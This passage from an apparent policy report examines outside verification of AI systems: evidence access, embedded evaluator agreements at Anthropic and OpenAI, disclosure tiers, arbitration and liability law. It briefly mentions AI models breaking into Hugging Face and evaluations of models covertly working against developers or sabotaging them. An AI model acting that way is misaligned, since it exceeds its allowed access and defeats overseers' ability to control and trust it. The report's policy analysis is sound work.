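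The first two experiments used small models built for the purpose, so the amounts will not carry over to a leading developer's system, but the pattern is still useful. A developer's offer of extra questions in place of internal access may be fair if the claim concerns bias, but it is a poor one if the verifier needs to know whether the developer's own evidence is genuine.

### When the evidence is missing

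A verifier that can report only a pass or a fail will be tempted to pass a system when its developer withholds information, because the verifier has no proof of a failure. Suppose verifiers ask 100 developers for their logs, and 20 of them have logs showing that their safeguards fail in long conversations. Those 20 refuse, and so do 20 others whose safeguards work but who worry about their customers' privacy.

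Suppose verifiers assess 100 systems, and the developers of 40 refuse to share their logs. Half of those 40 systems are unsafe, and the 60 with shared logs are all sound. If verifiers pass every system they cannot fault, all 100 pass, including the 20 unsafe ones. If they fail every system whose developer refuses, 20 sound systems fail. If they can report "insufficient evidence", the 60 systems with shared logs pass, and buyers learn that the other 40 are in doubt. The developers of the sound systems in that group then have a reason to share their logs safely, perhaps with names removed, and those who still refuse look worse.

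The example assumes that the logs show the problem and that buyers read the label. A timid verifier could also use the result to avoid offending a client. Kalkar and colleagues therefore recommend that reports separate what passed, what failed and what the verifier could not assess because information was missing. Reports should also name anyone who withheld information, since a developer that hid usage logs is in a different position from a hospital that never collected them.

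### The embedded agreements of 2026

For now, outside verifiers at the leading developers see only what their contracts allow. The investigation of OpenAI's July incident, in which its models broke into Hugging Face, set a low baseline for access. According to Goyal and colleagues, three researchers worked at OpenAI's offices for six days on seven pre-agreed questions, and could not query the main model involved. OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the researchers had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. One of the researchers, Ryan Greenblatt, called the agents' work "often missing key details, wrong, overconfident".

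In September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI both promised outside evaluators employee-like access. Amodei said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". By early October both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, two people told Reuters, in a report The Indian Express ran as *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. The companies feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval rights over the full text of reports.

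Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced the company's agreement with METR on October 15. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, Anthropic has three tiers of evaluator, and only those in the lowest tier need its approval to publish. OpenAI announced agreements with four evaluators on November 16, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* lists what each will examine.

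| Evaluator | What it examines or may see | Can the developer block a report? |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Access close to that of internal risk teams for six staff, excluding customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | No, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR can publicly question |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August risk report | Yes |
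| Accenture's Faculty at Anthropic | Model evaluations and adversarial tests, on access terms still unsettled in September | Yes, if Anthropic treats it like other new evaluators |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against their developers, using six researchers for four months | No, but it can redact confidential information |
| METR at OpenAI | Alignment and monitoring, mainly in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | No, on the same general terms |
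| Transluce at OpenAI | Gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests | No, on the same general terms |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | No, on the same general terms |

OpenAI's announcement, *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), also lets the company request delays in publication. Delay can weaken a finding as much as redaction does. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The public learned this nearly four months after July 15, although the threshold is meant to give early warning.

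That review also came with broader redaction rights than the October announcement describes. Anthropic could remove any non-public information, although METR could disclose the removals and whether the conclusions depended on the missing material. METR goes further in its March 2026 review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report. Having seen the redacted text, it assesses the scope of the redactions and tells readers whether it agrees with the company's reasons for them.

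Anthropic withholds details of its model architecture from METR's evaluators because they may also work for other companies, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. The company says it will generally try to share these details, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it. METR staff who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the embedded team's work.

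OpenAI's terms for evaluators fall short of what Altman promised. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI, points out that METR's scope at OpenAI is narrower than METR proposed and that Transluce can use only the models, documents and researchers OpenAI has approved. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the evaluators seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages (WXPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026)). OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no standards yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

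Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes OpenAI's programme to embed evaluators as voluntary work by credible partners, but says it falls short of Altman's pledge. That seems right, though Apollo's terms are better than the criticism suggests. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI can withhold material from Apollo because of technical difficulty, security or intellectual property, but not merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can also explain how redactions affect its conclusions.

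A larger weakness is that these are private agreements. If OpenAI cut Apollo's access, Apollo could complain publicly, but no legislator or hospital could enforce the contract. Charnock and colleagues recommend that developers grant reasonable requests unless they can give the evaluator a specific reason for refusing, and that evaluators publish detailed reports at least every quarter. They also describe exit clauses, which would let a developer block publication after seeing the results. Such clauses might persuade a nervous company to take part, but developers would be most likely to block the reports the public most needed.

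### Staff as a source

Employees often know about problems that nobody has written down. In the hypothetical case, a safety engineer at the developer might have seen the safeguards fail in long conversations months before the release, and could have told the verifier in ten minutes.

On October 9, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". According to AP's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that an investigation had found the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information. The three dispute that account and accuse OpenAI of putting its interests before safety. Korbak said that talking to METR was his job, and that he was told the problem was how he communicated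 with it. In a letter, the three said they feared that the company's communications about the firings had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Both accounts could be partly true, since a researcher can be doing an assigned job and still send an evaluator something that a reasonable policy forbids. To judge the dispute, an outsider would need to see the policy, the messages and any permission the researchers had, and OpenAI holds most of that. Other employees now know that contact with an outside evaluator came up in a dispute that ended three careers at the company, and some will say less as a result.

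Apollo's agreement, signed five weeks later, will not reassure them much. OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may talk to, although Apollo can suggest names. If anyone else approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can report that it declined.

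The confirmation rule has a reasonable purpose, which is to stop evaluators from publishing rumors as findings. The rule about approaches is harder to defend, because an employee who wants to warn an evaluator about managers has to accept that managers will hear of it. Anthropic, by contrast, encourages staff to share information with the METR team as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk. METR has also proposed that developers allow private interviews.

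California's SB 53 protects employees who work on critical safety risks if they report a serious danger to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. Private evaluators are not among the recipients it lists. A legislature that relied on verifiers could add licensed verifiers to the list and limit what employees may share with them.

### Who reads which version

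Developers have good reasons not to publish everything a verifier sees. Kalkar and colleagues propose giving different readers different versions:

- The developer and the public body overseeing verifiers would receive the full report, with its confidential evidence.
- Organisations that use the system would receive the findings relevant to their own use.
- Everyone could read a public statement of what the verifier tested, the overall result and its limits.
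- Policymakers and standards bodies would also receive anonymous results combined from many evaluations.

The public overseer matters most, because it could compare the full report with the public statement and notice a misleading summary. In the hypothetical case, an official would have seen that a claim about safeguards in general rested on three weeks of short conversations. The hospital would have received only the public statement if it was not the developer's customer. The public statement therefore needs enough detail for people whom a model might harm even if they never use it.

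SB 53 already requires the largest developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments, including how far they involved outside evaluators. Developers may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details, but they must describe the redactions and keep the originals for five years. No American AI law in force routinely gives a public body a verifier's full confidential report, but California's November proposals would.

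Secrecy can be made conditional, as it is in American financial regulation. When the board that inspects company auditors criticises an audit firm's quality controls, the law keeps the criticism private for 12 months, and the board publishes it only if the firm has not fixed the problem by then. An AI version would need a much shorter period, since Anthropic took less than 24 hours to fix one bug that METR had found.

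Even the public statement can create a security risk. A hospital needs to know if conversations longer than 20 turns were not tested, but disclosing this also shows attackers where to start. Attackers can try long conversations without the hint, however, while the hospital has no other way to learn that nobody checked them. A sensible rule would let the developer repair a known failure before publication, but not hide the limits of a test. The method of attack could stay in the full report.

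A public body that holds the full report might also leak it or have to release it. Federal freedom-of-information law exempts confidential commercial information, which would probably cover most of a developer's material. Developers also worry that courts could make them disclose written findings. Charnock and colleagues mention Capital One, which a federal court ordered to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach.

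Ajeya Cotra, an AI safety researcher, questions how much anyone can delegate to experts who review evidence in confidence. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Cotra argues that the science of loss-of-control risk is too young for auditing in the usual sense, because companies do not make standard claims that an auditor could confirm or refute, and there are no settled ways to measure the danger. If experts could reasonably disagree about the same evidence, a summary by one of them mainly gives the public that expert's opinion.

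The argument is strongest for risks like that one and weaker for the hypothetical safeguards, because a competent team can count successful attacks on them. Tiered disclosure suits claims about such safeguards. For claims about risks like that one, the public version should include as much of the underlying evidence and reasoning as security allows.

### Settling a refusal

Under present contracts, a developer's refusal of a verifier's request is usually final. Kalkar and colleagues would let an arbitration authority make the final decision instead. The verifier's test plan would list the evidence it needed and why, and the body overseeing verifiers would check that the requests were proportionate. A developer that objected would have to propose an alternative. If the two sides still disagreed, the arbiter would decide whether the alternative was good enough, and its decision would bind both.

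European law already settles some similar disputes this way. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, approved researchers can request data from the largest online platforms through a national regulator. A platform has 15 days to object that it does not have the data or that sharing them would seriously endanger security or trade secrets. If it objects, it must suggest another way to meet the request, and the regulator decides. The EU Court of Justice took a similar approach in a 2025 case about an Austrian woman who was refused a phone contract after an automated credit check. It held that a company claiming trade secrecy must show the disputed information to a data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the interests on both sides.

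In the hypothetical case, the verifier would ask for logs of long conversations, and the developer would object that they contain customers' private messages. The developer might instead offer 500 anonymised transcripts that it had chosen itself. An arbiter could allow the anonymising but order a random sample drawn in the verifier's presence.

The arbiter would need technical staff to judge whether a substitute was equivalent, and the results from Goyal and colleagues suggest the answer will differ from claim to claim. It would also need to rule quickly, because a developer that can release its model during a dispute gains by prolonging it. One remedy would be to publish "access refused, dispute pending" until the arbiter rules. An American law would be safer if a government agency issued the final order, since private bodies that compel companies to hand over evidence have had difficulty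 in the courts. No American AI law has created such an arbiter.

### How an outsider could object

Developers can see and correct findings before anyone else. Patients, hospitals and independent researchers have fewer chances to see or challenge them, and most existing rights do not cover a private verifier's findings.

| Route | In law today | Still a proposal or absent |
|---|---|---|
| Complain | California's AB 1405 lets anyone report a registered auditor once the register opens. The EU AI Act lets anyone report a suspected breach to a national authority | A duty to investigate each serious complaint about a finding and reply |
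| Comment | US agencies must normally invite comments on binding rules | Comments on an individual test plan or finding |
| Ask for a review | People affected by information that a US federal agency publishes can ask the agency to correct it | An outsider's right to have a private verifier's finding reviewed |
| Repeat the test | The Digital Services Act gives approved researchers access to data from the largest platforms | Guaranteed access to AI models and legal protection for good-faith testing |

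The right to request corrections under the Information Quality Act of 2000 would cover a public assessment by the Commerce Department's AI testing unit, but not reports by METR or an IVO. California's SB 53 set up a channel for the public to report critical safety incidents. Goyal and colleagues note that the law defines these incidents so narrowly that the Hugging Face attack did not trigger mandatory reporting.

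New York City shows how little a right to complain can achieve by itself. Since 2023, employers there that use certain automated hiring tools have had to get an independent bias audit and publish a summary. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) found published audits from only 18 of 391 employers. Some of the others may not have used a tool that the law covers, but outsiders could not tell, because employers largely decide for themselves whether it applies. The city received two complaints in two years, according to a 2025 audit by the New York State Comptroller. Applicants whom software rejects may never learn that it was used, and so may not know to complain. Hospital patients would have even less chance of tracing their harm to a verifier's test.

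Comment periods work best early, when the verifier can still change its plan. If the verifier in the hypothetical case had published its plan for two weeks, a security researcher might have asked about long conversations in time for them to be added. Rivals could use the comment period to delay the work, and some plans would reveal too much to attackers, so an overseer would need the power to shorten the period or consult a vetted group instead. Inviting comments on a finished finding would hold up every release and mostly attract people with an interest in the outcome.

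Kalkar and colleagues propose sending contested findings to a panel of other licensed verifiers that had no part in the original work. Their scheme gives the developer a formal opportunity to dispute a finding. Outsiders should get the same opportunity, because they are the ones likely to object to a finding that is too generous. The panel would need to filter out frivolous requests, for example by requiring new evidence that another team can reproduce. The US Food and Drug Administration already has to respond to petitions from any member of the public, usually within 180 days, though it often responds first that it needs more time. That would be too slow for an AI model that its developer updates every few weeks.

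Researchers can supply such evidence without anyone's permission when the claim concerns a model on public sale. In the hypothetical case, an academic with an ordinary account could have used long conversations to test the safeguards. The developer might have suspended the account for trying to bypass them, which is why Charnock and colleagues cite proposals for a safe harbour that would protect good-faith testers from suspension and lawsuits. However, nobody outside the company can repeat a test of its internal monitoring.

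If the academic had found the flaw two weeks before the attack and written to the verifier, the laws described here would not have required the verifier to reply. Requiring verifiers to answer credible challenges in writing, and to send a copy to the licensing agency, would impose very little burden and would have alerted an official who could ask about the flaw.

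## What courts do with a verifier's findings

An unanswered letter like the academic's could resurface after the attack, when patients sue and their lawyers demand the verifier's files. An injured person who sues can make the developer and the verifier answer questions under oath. Lawmakers can narrow that right by deciding in advance how much weight courts must give a verifier's finding. If the finding carries enough weight, the case ends before anyone asks about long conversations.

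### Five weights for the same finding

Each row of this table gives the verifier more of the decision than the row above.

| Legal weight | What the finding does | Who decides whether the developer was careful | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert evidence | Goes to the jury with everything else | The jury | California's SB 813 as enacted |
| Support for a defence | Helps the developer prove a defence that a statute offers | The jury, on the statute's terms | Ohio's 2018 data security law |
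| Rebuttable presumption | Makes the court assume reasonable care until someone shows otherwise | The verifier, unless the injured person has contrary evidence | SB 813 as amended in spring 2025 |
| Immunity | Ends the claim | The verifier | SB 813 in March 2025 |
| Condition of release | Keeps a failed model off the market | The verifier, or an official who follows its advice | EU checks on some biometric systems |

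A verifier's finding can be used as expert evidence, much like a doctor's testimony in a malpractice case. The judge first decides whether the method is reliable enough for the jury to hear about it. The opposing lawyer can then cross-examine the verifier, and the jury can disbelieve the answers. A court can find negligence even when a practice is common. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court found tugboat owners at fault for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, although few owners supplied radios then. A jury could likewise decide that testing only short conversations was careless even if every verifier did it.

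Ohio's law gives businesses that followed a recognised cybersecurity framework a defence against claims that poor security led to a data breach. The business must prove that it followed the framework, and an outside assessment would be useful evidence. Connecticut's pilot scheme treats a verification as "evidentiary support", which suggests a similar or perhaps slightly weaker role.

A condition of release differs from the other four weights because the verifier acts before anyone is hurt. A developer it turns down has a strong reason to challenge the decision in court, while the people a wrongly approved model might harm do not yet know they are at risk. A pass could still carry any of the other four weights in a later lawsuit.

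Kalkar and colleagues' principle that findings are "evidence, not verdicts" would rule out the bottom three rows, at least where the verifier's finding settles the matter. They reason that a verifier checks one version of a system under stated conditions, whereas a jury has to judge everything the developer knew and did, including what happened after the test. The principle also keeps the verifier answerable, because nobody would need to question it in court if the law had already accepted its conclusion.

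Another reason not to fix a finding's weight by statute is that developers may shop for a lenient verifier. A jury that hears about four failed attempts can discount the pass that followed, but under a fixed weight that pass would count as much as one on the first attempt.

The principle creates uncertainty. After a disaster, jurors may think the danger was obvious all along, and few of them can judge a dispute about testing methods. A developer that paid for careful verification might lose anyway and then doubt that it was worth paying for. Judges can appoint a neutral expert to help with the technical questions, but this does little to correct for hindsight.

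### The protection that California dropped

SB 813 was originally much more generous to developers. Fathom, its sponsor, wanted companies to volunteer for certification in a risk area such as children's safety in exchange for some protection from lawsuits, according to Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025). In the March 2025 version, a developer could defeat a claim for injury or property damage by showing that a designated private body had certified its system at the time, unless the developer had committed intentional misconduct.

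The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) called the bill's protection "near total immunity". The committee read the protection as extending to companies that used a certified system, and gave the example of a business that notices serious safety problems in its self-driving cars and sends them out anyway. If one of those cars killed a pedestrian, the family could not sue the business or the developer. The certifier might lose its designation, but the bill would not have compensated the family.

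Supporters had a reasonable case. The Reason Foundation's *California's Senate Bill 813 is a novel approach to AI safety* praised the bill for offering developers predictability and rewarding early action, instead of leaving courts to set the rules through lawsuits. A group of academics and civil society experts argued that technology was moving too fast for traditional agencies and that independent experts could write better standards while still answering to government. The scheme was also voluntary, so it needed some reward to attract developers.

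The committee's staff thought that the trust of customers and government buyers might be reward enough. They worried that a certified developer would have little reason to keep looking for new dangers, and that certifiers competing for clients would lower their standards. The Consumer Attorneys of California, who represent injured people and earn their living from such lawsuits, pointed out that a developer could already tell a jury it had followed a good standard, so the shield would matter most when the standard was bad. Fathom had a less obvious interest, having told the committee that probably only a handful of organisations, including itself, could qualify as certifiers.

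Senator Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, agreed in April 2025 to replace the defence with a rebuttable presumption of due care, which an injured person could overcome with admissible evidence that the court found contrary to it. This weakened developers' protection more than it might seem, because anyone who sues for negligence already has to prove that the defendant was careless, so a patient with a real case would have brought such evidence anyway. The presumption would have most hurt patients who suspected a problem but could not yet prove it, because developers could have used it to press for dismissal or a cheap settlement.

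By January 2026 the presumption had gone too. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), an analysis of the June version, lists no rule on how much weight an audit carries in court. The final amendments added one. The enacted text on CalMatters' website makes the fact that an audit "has been performed" to an identified standard "relevant to, but not conclusive of," a lawsuit over harm from AI. The law adds that failing to meet a standard does not by itself create liability, and that the state does not endorse any AI system by publishing its criteria.

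Mondaq's legal summary says the meaning of the rule is unclear but suggests that courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor. However, the rule refers to performing an audit and does not mention passing it, so a patient could also use an audit against a developer that never fixed the serious defects it listed. Such an audit would probably help the patient more than a clean one would help the developer, since ignoring a written warning is hard to explain to a jury.

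### Taking the hospital attack to court

Suppose a patient suffered lasting injuries because the attack delayed an operation. California's general rule makes people responsible for injuries caused by their lack of ordinary care. To win against the developer, the patient would have to prove that the developer owed a duty to people in the patient's position, that it failed to take reasonable care, that this failure caused the injury, and that the injury was real.

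Causation would be difficult to prove. The developer would argue that the attackers caused the harm and could have used another tool. But a foreseeable crime by someone else does not automatically excuse a company, and this developer had hired a verifier to test safeguards against exactly that crime. The patient would still need records showing that the attackers used the model and that its help mattered. California's AB 316 also bars a developer from defending itself by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the bill.

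To show it had taken reasonable care, the developer would present the verifier's pass. The patient's lawyer would ask which conversations the verifier had tested, and the defence would weaken if the report covered only those of up to 20 turns. It would weaken much more if the safety engineer testified to having seen the safeguards fail months earlier. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues that AI companies have a duty to document their safety practices throughout development and disclose them to an independent auditor. If a court accepted this duty, hiding the engineer's discovery from the verifier would itself be careless, whatever the verifier concluded.

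The hospital might have a weaker claim than its patient if it lost only revenue, because California courts rarely let people recover purely financial losses from a negligent stranger. In 2019 the state's Supreme Court rejected such claims from businesses near a huge gas leak in Los Angeles.

Suing the verifier is harder, mainly because the patient has to show that the verifier owed them a duty. Two California cases suggest how a court might think about this. In *Hanberry v. Hearst* (1969), a woman slipped in new shoes that carried the *Good Housekeeping* magazine seal. An appeals court let her sue the magazine's publisher for negligently vouching for the shoes, because she said she had relied on the seal when she bought them. In *Bily v. Arthur Young* (1992), investors lost money after trusting a careless audit. The California Supreme Court held that an auditor generally owes ordinary care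 only to its client, but that people the auditor specifically meant to influence can sue over a negligent misstatement.

The patient did not rely on the verifier's pass and had probably never heard of the verifier. A better argument would use a rule that California courts accept. Under it, people who take on work they should recognise as necessary to protect others can be liable to those others if, for example, someone's reliance on the work leads to the harm. The developer relied on the pass when it released the model. That may be enough, but no court has applied the rule to an AI verifier.

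The patient would still have to show that the verifier's work was careless by the standards of the time. A verifier has a strong defence if it wrote "we did not test conversations longer than 20 turns", but not if it ignored the academic's letter.

### Immunity for the verifier

Both licensing proposals in Congress would stop most such lawsuits. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* says licensed verifiers are "immune from claims of loss from an AI model they have audited" and mentions no exception. The draft leaves ordinary negligence law in place for developers, so the patient could still sue the model's developer.

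The U.S. House of Representatives' bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), contains a narrower version of this immunity, which covers losses from a catastrophic risk that materialises. The only exception is for wilful misconduct that causes death or serious physical injury, which the injured person must prove by "clear and convincing" evidence. A verifier that followed the rules and official guidance would not count as having committed wilful misconduct. Courts could not order a verifier to hand over documents until it had a chance to seek dismissal, which would make misconduct difficult to prove because the evidence would usually be in those documents.

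The best argument for immunity is that verification may not survive without it. A verifier with $20 million cannot pay a $1 billion judgment, insurers may refuse to cover the verifier, and careful firms would be the first to leave. Those that stayed might refuse difficult models or add heavy disclaimers to each finding. The developer controls the model and earns most of the money from it, so the developer should bear most of the loss.

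But a verifier that can lose only its licence has less reason to spend an extra three weeks on testing. Protecting verifiers that follow official guidance weakens that incentive further, because a verifier that followed outdated guidance would be safe. Congress could instead let injured people sue for gross carelessness and cap the damages, perhaps at a multiple of the verifier's fee. German law already caps what company auditors owe for ordinary negligence. With a cap, the patient would get little money from the verifier but would keep the right to demand its records and question its staff.

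The FRONTIER AI Act's wording could also leave a verifier with less to fear from a larger disaster. Its threshold for a catastrophic risk is much like California's, at more than 50 people or $1 billion in a single incident. If the attack seriously injured ten patients, they could try to sue the verifier under state law because the immunity would probably not apply, though it probably would if an attack on many hospitals injured a thousand. The immunity does not seem to cover a developer's claim for sales lost to a mistaken fail either, so a verifier could face more legal risk from being too strict than from wrongly approving a catastrophic model.

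The bill takes its definition of wilful misconduct from a 2005 law that protects makers of emergency medicines and vaccines. That law also set up a compensation programme for people with serious injuries, but the bill does not create a fund.

### What TÜV Rheinland owed the women with PIP implants

The longest legal fight over a private certifier in Europe came after the breast implant maker Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) fraudulently used industrial silicone in its products. PIP went bankrupt in 2010, and hundreds of thousands of women had its implants. Many of them sought compensation from TÜV Rheinland, the German notified body that had approved PIP's quality system. PIP's insurance covered harm only in France, and in 2020 the EU Court of Justice rejected a German patient's challenge to that limit. For many women elsewhere, the certifier was therefore the only solvent company left to sue.

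TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 but never inspected the company's business records or ordered tests of the implants. Elisabeth Schmitt, a German woman who had received the implants in 2008, sued for €40,000. She argued that invoices and delivery notes would have shown that PIP was not buying enough of the approved silicone.

In *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (2017), the Court of Justice held that notified bodies had no general duty to make surprise visits, examine products or read business records. However, once a notified body had evidence that a device might not meet the requirements, it had to take all necessary steps to do its job properly. The Court also said that the EU directive was meant to protect patients, but that national law determined whether they could claim damages from a notified body. Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected Schmitt's claim that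 June because nothing had alerted TÜV Rheinland to the fraud. In 2020, in another PIP case, the same court accepted that a notified body could in principle owe patients damages.

French courts were eventually more sympathetic, but they took years to agree. In 2013 a commercial court in Toulon found that TÜV Rheinland had neglected its duties of control and vigilance. An appeals court in Aix-en-Provence overturned that judgment in 2015. In January 2017 the Toulon court ruled against the company in a second case and ordered it to pay €3,000 each to about 20,000 women, or €60 million in total. France's highest court set aside the 2015 decision in 2018, and in May 2021 the Paris Court of Appeal reheard that case and found the company negligent. More than a decade after the fraud came to light, judges in two neighbouring countries had reached different conclusions about the same visits under the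 same EU directive.

The useful part of *Schmitt* for an AI verifier is the duty to act on a warning. Under a similar rule, the verifier in the hypothetical case would not have been at fault for failing to think of long conversations, but it could not have ignored the academic who showed that they broke the safeguards. This rule is fairer than blaming a verifier for everything it missed, but it gives verifiers a reason not to look for warnings. The EU later reduced that incentive for medical devices by requiring surprise inspections. An AI law could do something similar by requiring verifiers to run some unannounced tests and keep a public address for reports of flaws.

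### Challenging a wrong pass or a wrong fail

Before the attack, almost no one could have asked an American court to overturn the verifier's pass. Courts can review the decisions of public agencies, but the pass was a private firm's opinion. If an agency had relied on it, a patients' group could have tried to challenge the agency, but in federal court the group would have needed standing, which requires an actual or imminent personal injury that a ruling could prevent or repair. In *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously refused to hear doctors who objected to looser rules on an abortion drug they did not prescribe. A hospital worried that strangers might misuse a model would struggle for similar reasons.

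California's courts sometimes let residents enforce a public duty without showing a personal injury. But a court can only order an agency to do what the law requires, and the Government Operations Agency has no duty to investigate a complaint about a verifier. A rival developer might have an easier route than any patient, because federal law lets companies sue competitors over false advertising that costs them sales, and a false claim that a product was "independently verified as safe" could qualify.

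The FRONTIER AI Act relies on officials for this job. The Commerce Department could order a fresh assessment to "reproduce or validate" an earlier finding. State attorneys general who opted in would receive the verifiers' reports and could sue developers that broke the bill's rules on verification. This approach is better for the hospital because an official does not have to wait for an injury, though it depends on the official wanting to know.

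The developer has much clearer rights when a verifier wrongly fails its model. Under the FRONTIER AI Act, the dispute would run as follows if the verifier believed that disaster was imminent:

1. The verifier refers the matter to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours of reaching that conclusion.
2. The Secretary may issue a provisional order suspending the model, normally after letting the developer respond and fix the problem.
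3. The developer has 10 days to request a hearing, and the Secretary must rule within 30 days of the request.
4. The Secretary may then issue a final order, which lasts 90 days and is renewable on new findings.
5. The developer can ask the federal district court in Washington to overturn the final order if it is arbitrary or otherwise unlawful.

The Secretary would carry the burden of proof at the hearing. A provisional order would lapse after 45 days at most, and no court could review it during that time except on constitutional grounds. A developer with a safe model could therefore lose six weeks of sales before a judge looked at the evidence. Anthropic's draft bill would instead make the Commerce Department persuade a judge first, which would leave the public bearing the risk during the delay. Six weeks is a long time in this industry, but a judge can't undo an attack that happens while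 the lawyers are arguing. Provisional orders therefore seem the better arrangement as long as officials use them rarely. Officials would have to give Congress their reasons within three days, which should help limit their use.

If no order followed, a developer that believed a published fail had cost it customers might still sue for defamation, or for breach of contract if it had hired the verifier. American law makes defamation claims hard to win. In *Bose v. Consumers Union* (1984), the loudspeaker company sued over a review that said the sound of instruments tended to wander about the room. The description was inaccurate, but Bose lost because the magazine had not knowingly or recklessly published a falsehood. A verifier that published an honest mistake about a leading developer would probably have the same protection.

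### Judges who defer to an audit

Courts also review decisions that government agencies make with AI. In *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026), Nicholas Caputo, a law professor at Johns Hopkins University, counts 3,611 AI uses reported by American federal agencies, 445 of them "high-impact". Caputo proposes that judges defer more to an agency's AI-assisted decision if the agency has audited its system against set standards of quality, fairness and accuracy.

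The proposal would also require the agency to keep a dossier on each system, covering its purpose, evaluation, monitoring and versions. A significant change to the model would require a new public process if it amounted to changing the rule the system applied. This would stop an agency from relying on an audit of a model it had since replaced.

Caputo is trying to solve a real problem for judges, who have long had to review technical decisions they do not fully understand. Caputo quotes Justice John Paul Stevens admitting, "When I get so confused, I go with the agency." Judges stopped deferring to agencies on the meaning of ambiguous laws in 2024, but they still need a way to assess scientific and technical work. One audit of a whole system can also cover thousands of decisions, so the cost of oversight need not rise with every claim.

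The idea assumes that judges have good reason to trust the auditors. A judge who cannot tell whether an agency's system is accurate will find it just as hard to tell whether the audit was sound. Someone else would have to vouch for the auditor, write the standards and notice when they became outdated. Most of the bodies that might do this for AI do not exist yet. An agency that chose and paid its own auditor could also look for a lenient one, just as a developer can.

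Even a good audit measures how a system performs in general, while a person in court is usually concerned with one decision. If an audited system handles a million benefit claims a year and gets 98% of them right, it may deserve to pass, but 20,000 people still get the wrong answer. A court could reasonably defer to the audit when someone challenges the agency's choice of system, but it would be unfair if that deference prevented one of the 20,000 from showing that their own claim was valid. Caputo acknowledges that agencies would need testing suited to each field, continued monitoring and legal safeguards. Those safeguards should include a right to individual review.

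### When a safety claim misleads the public

The FTC can pursue a company for a deceptive claim even if no patient has been injured. A claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. Companies must also have a reasonable basis for factual claims before they make them. If the developer advertised that its safeguards "stop the public" from hacking with the model, three weeks of short tests would be a poor basis for such a broad claim. The verifier's pass would help the developer only if the advertisement claimed no more than the verifier had tested.

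Verifiers can make deceptive claims too. TRUSTe, a company that sold privacy seals to websites, promised to recheck its clients every year. In 2014 the FTC alleged that it had skipped the check more than 1,000 times, and the company agreed to pay $200,000. The case was easy to prove because TRUSTe had promised something that could be counted. A claim that a verifier's testing is "rigorous" would be much harder to challenge.

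The FTC has relied on private verifiers, with mixed results. A 2012 privacy settlement required Facebook to hire an outside assessor every two years. PwC judged Facebook's privacy controls effective in a report covering early 2015 to early 2017. Facebook learned during that period that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained its users' data, but the public did not find out how serious this was until 2018.

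In October 2026 the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law, CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. It reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, and people at other AI companies received similar demands. Anthropic said the inquiry could bring significant costs and changes to how it designs its models. The subpoenas seek evidence and do not establish that either company misled anyone.

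These powers let the FTC demand records that a developer would rather not share, which most verifiers cannot do. Its inquiries could show whether a company's public safety claims matched its internal test results and what it told its outside evaluators. The agency can do less for injured people. In 2021 the Supreme Court ruled that the main statute the FTC had used to win money for consumers did not authorize refunds, and patients who never bought the product would have had a weak claim to one anyway. A typical first case ends in an order telling the company to stop, with fines if it disobeys.

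## Whether a verifier's authority is legitimate

Courts and agencies such as the FTC can decide whether a verifier has broken the law, but a verifier that breaks no law may still have poor grounds for its influence over developers, buyers and patients. Political theorists have argued for decades about the same problem with central banks, regulators and the European Union. Defenders of an unelected body usually argue that elected officials gave it its power, that it gets good results, that it follows fair procedures, or that the people it affects have agreed to it.

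Two invented cases help test these arguments. In both, a popular government has promised to put a new AI model in every small business before the next election, and it badly wants the model to pass verification.

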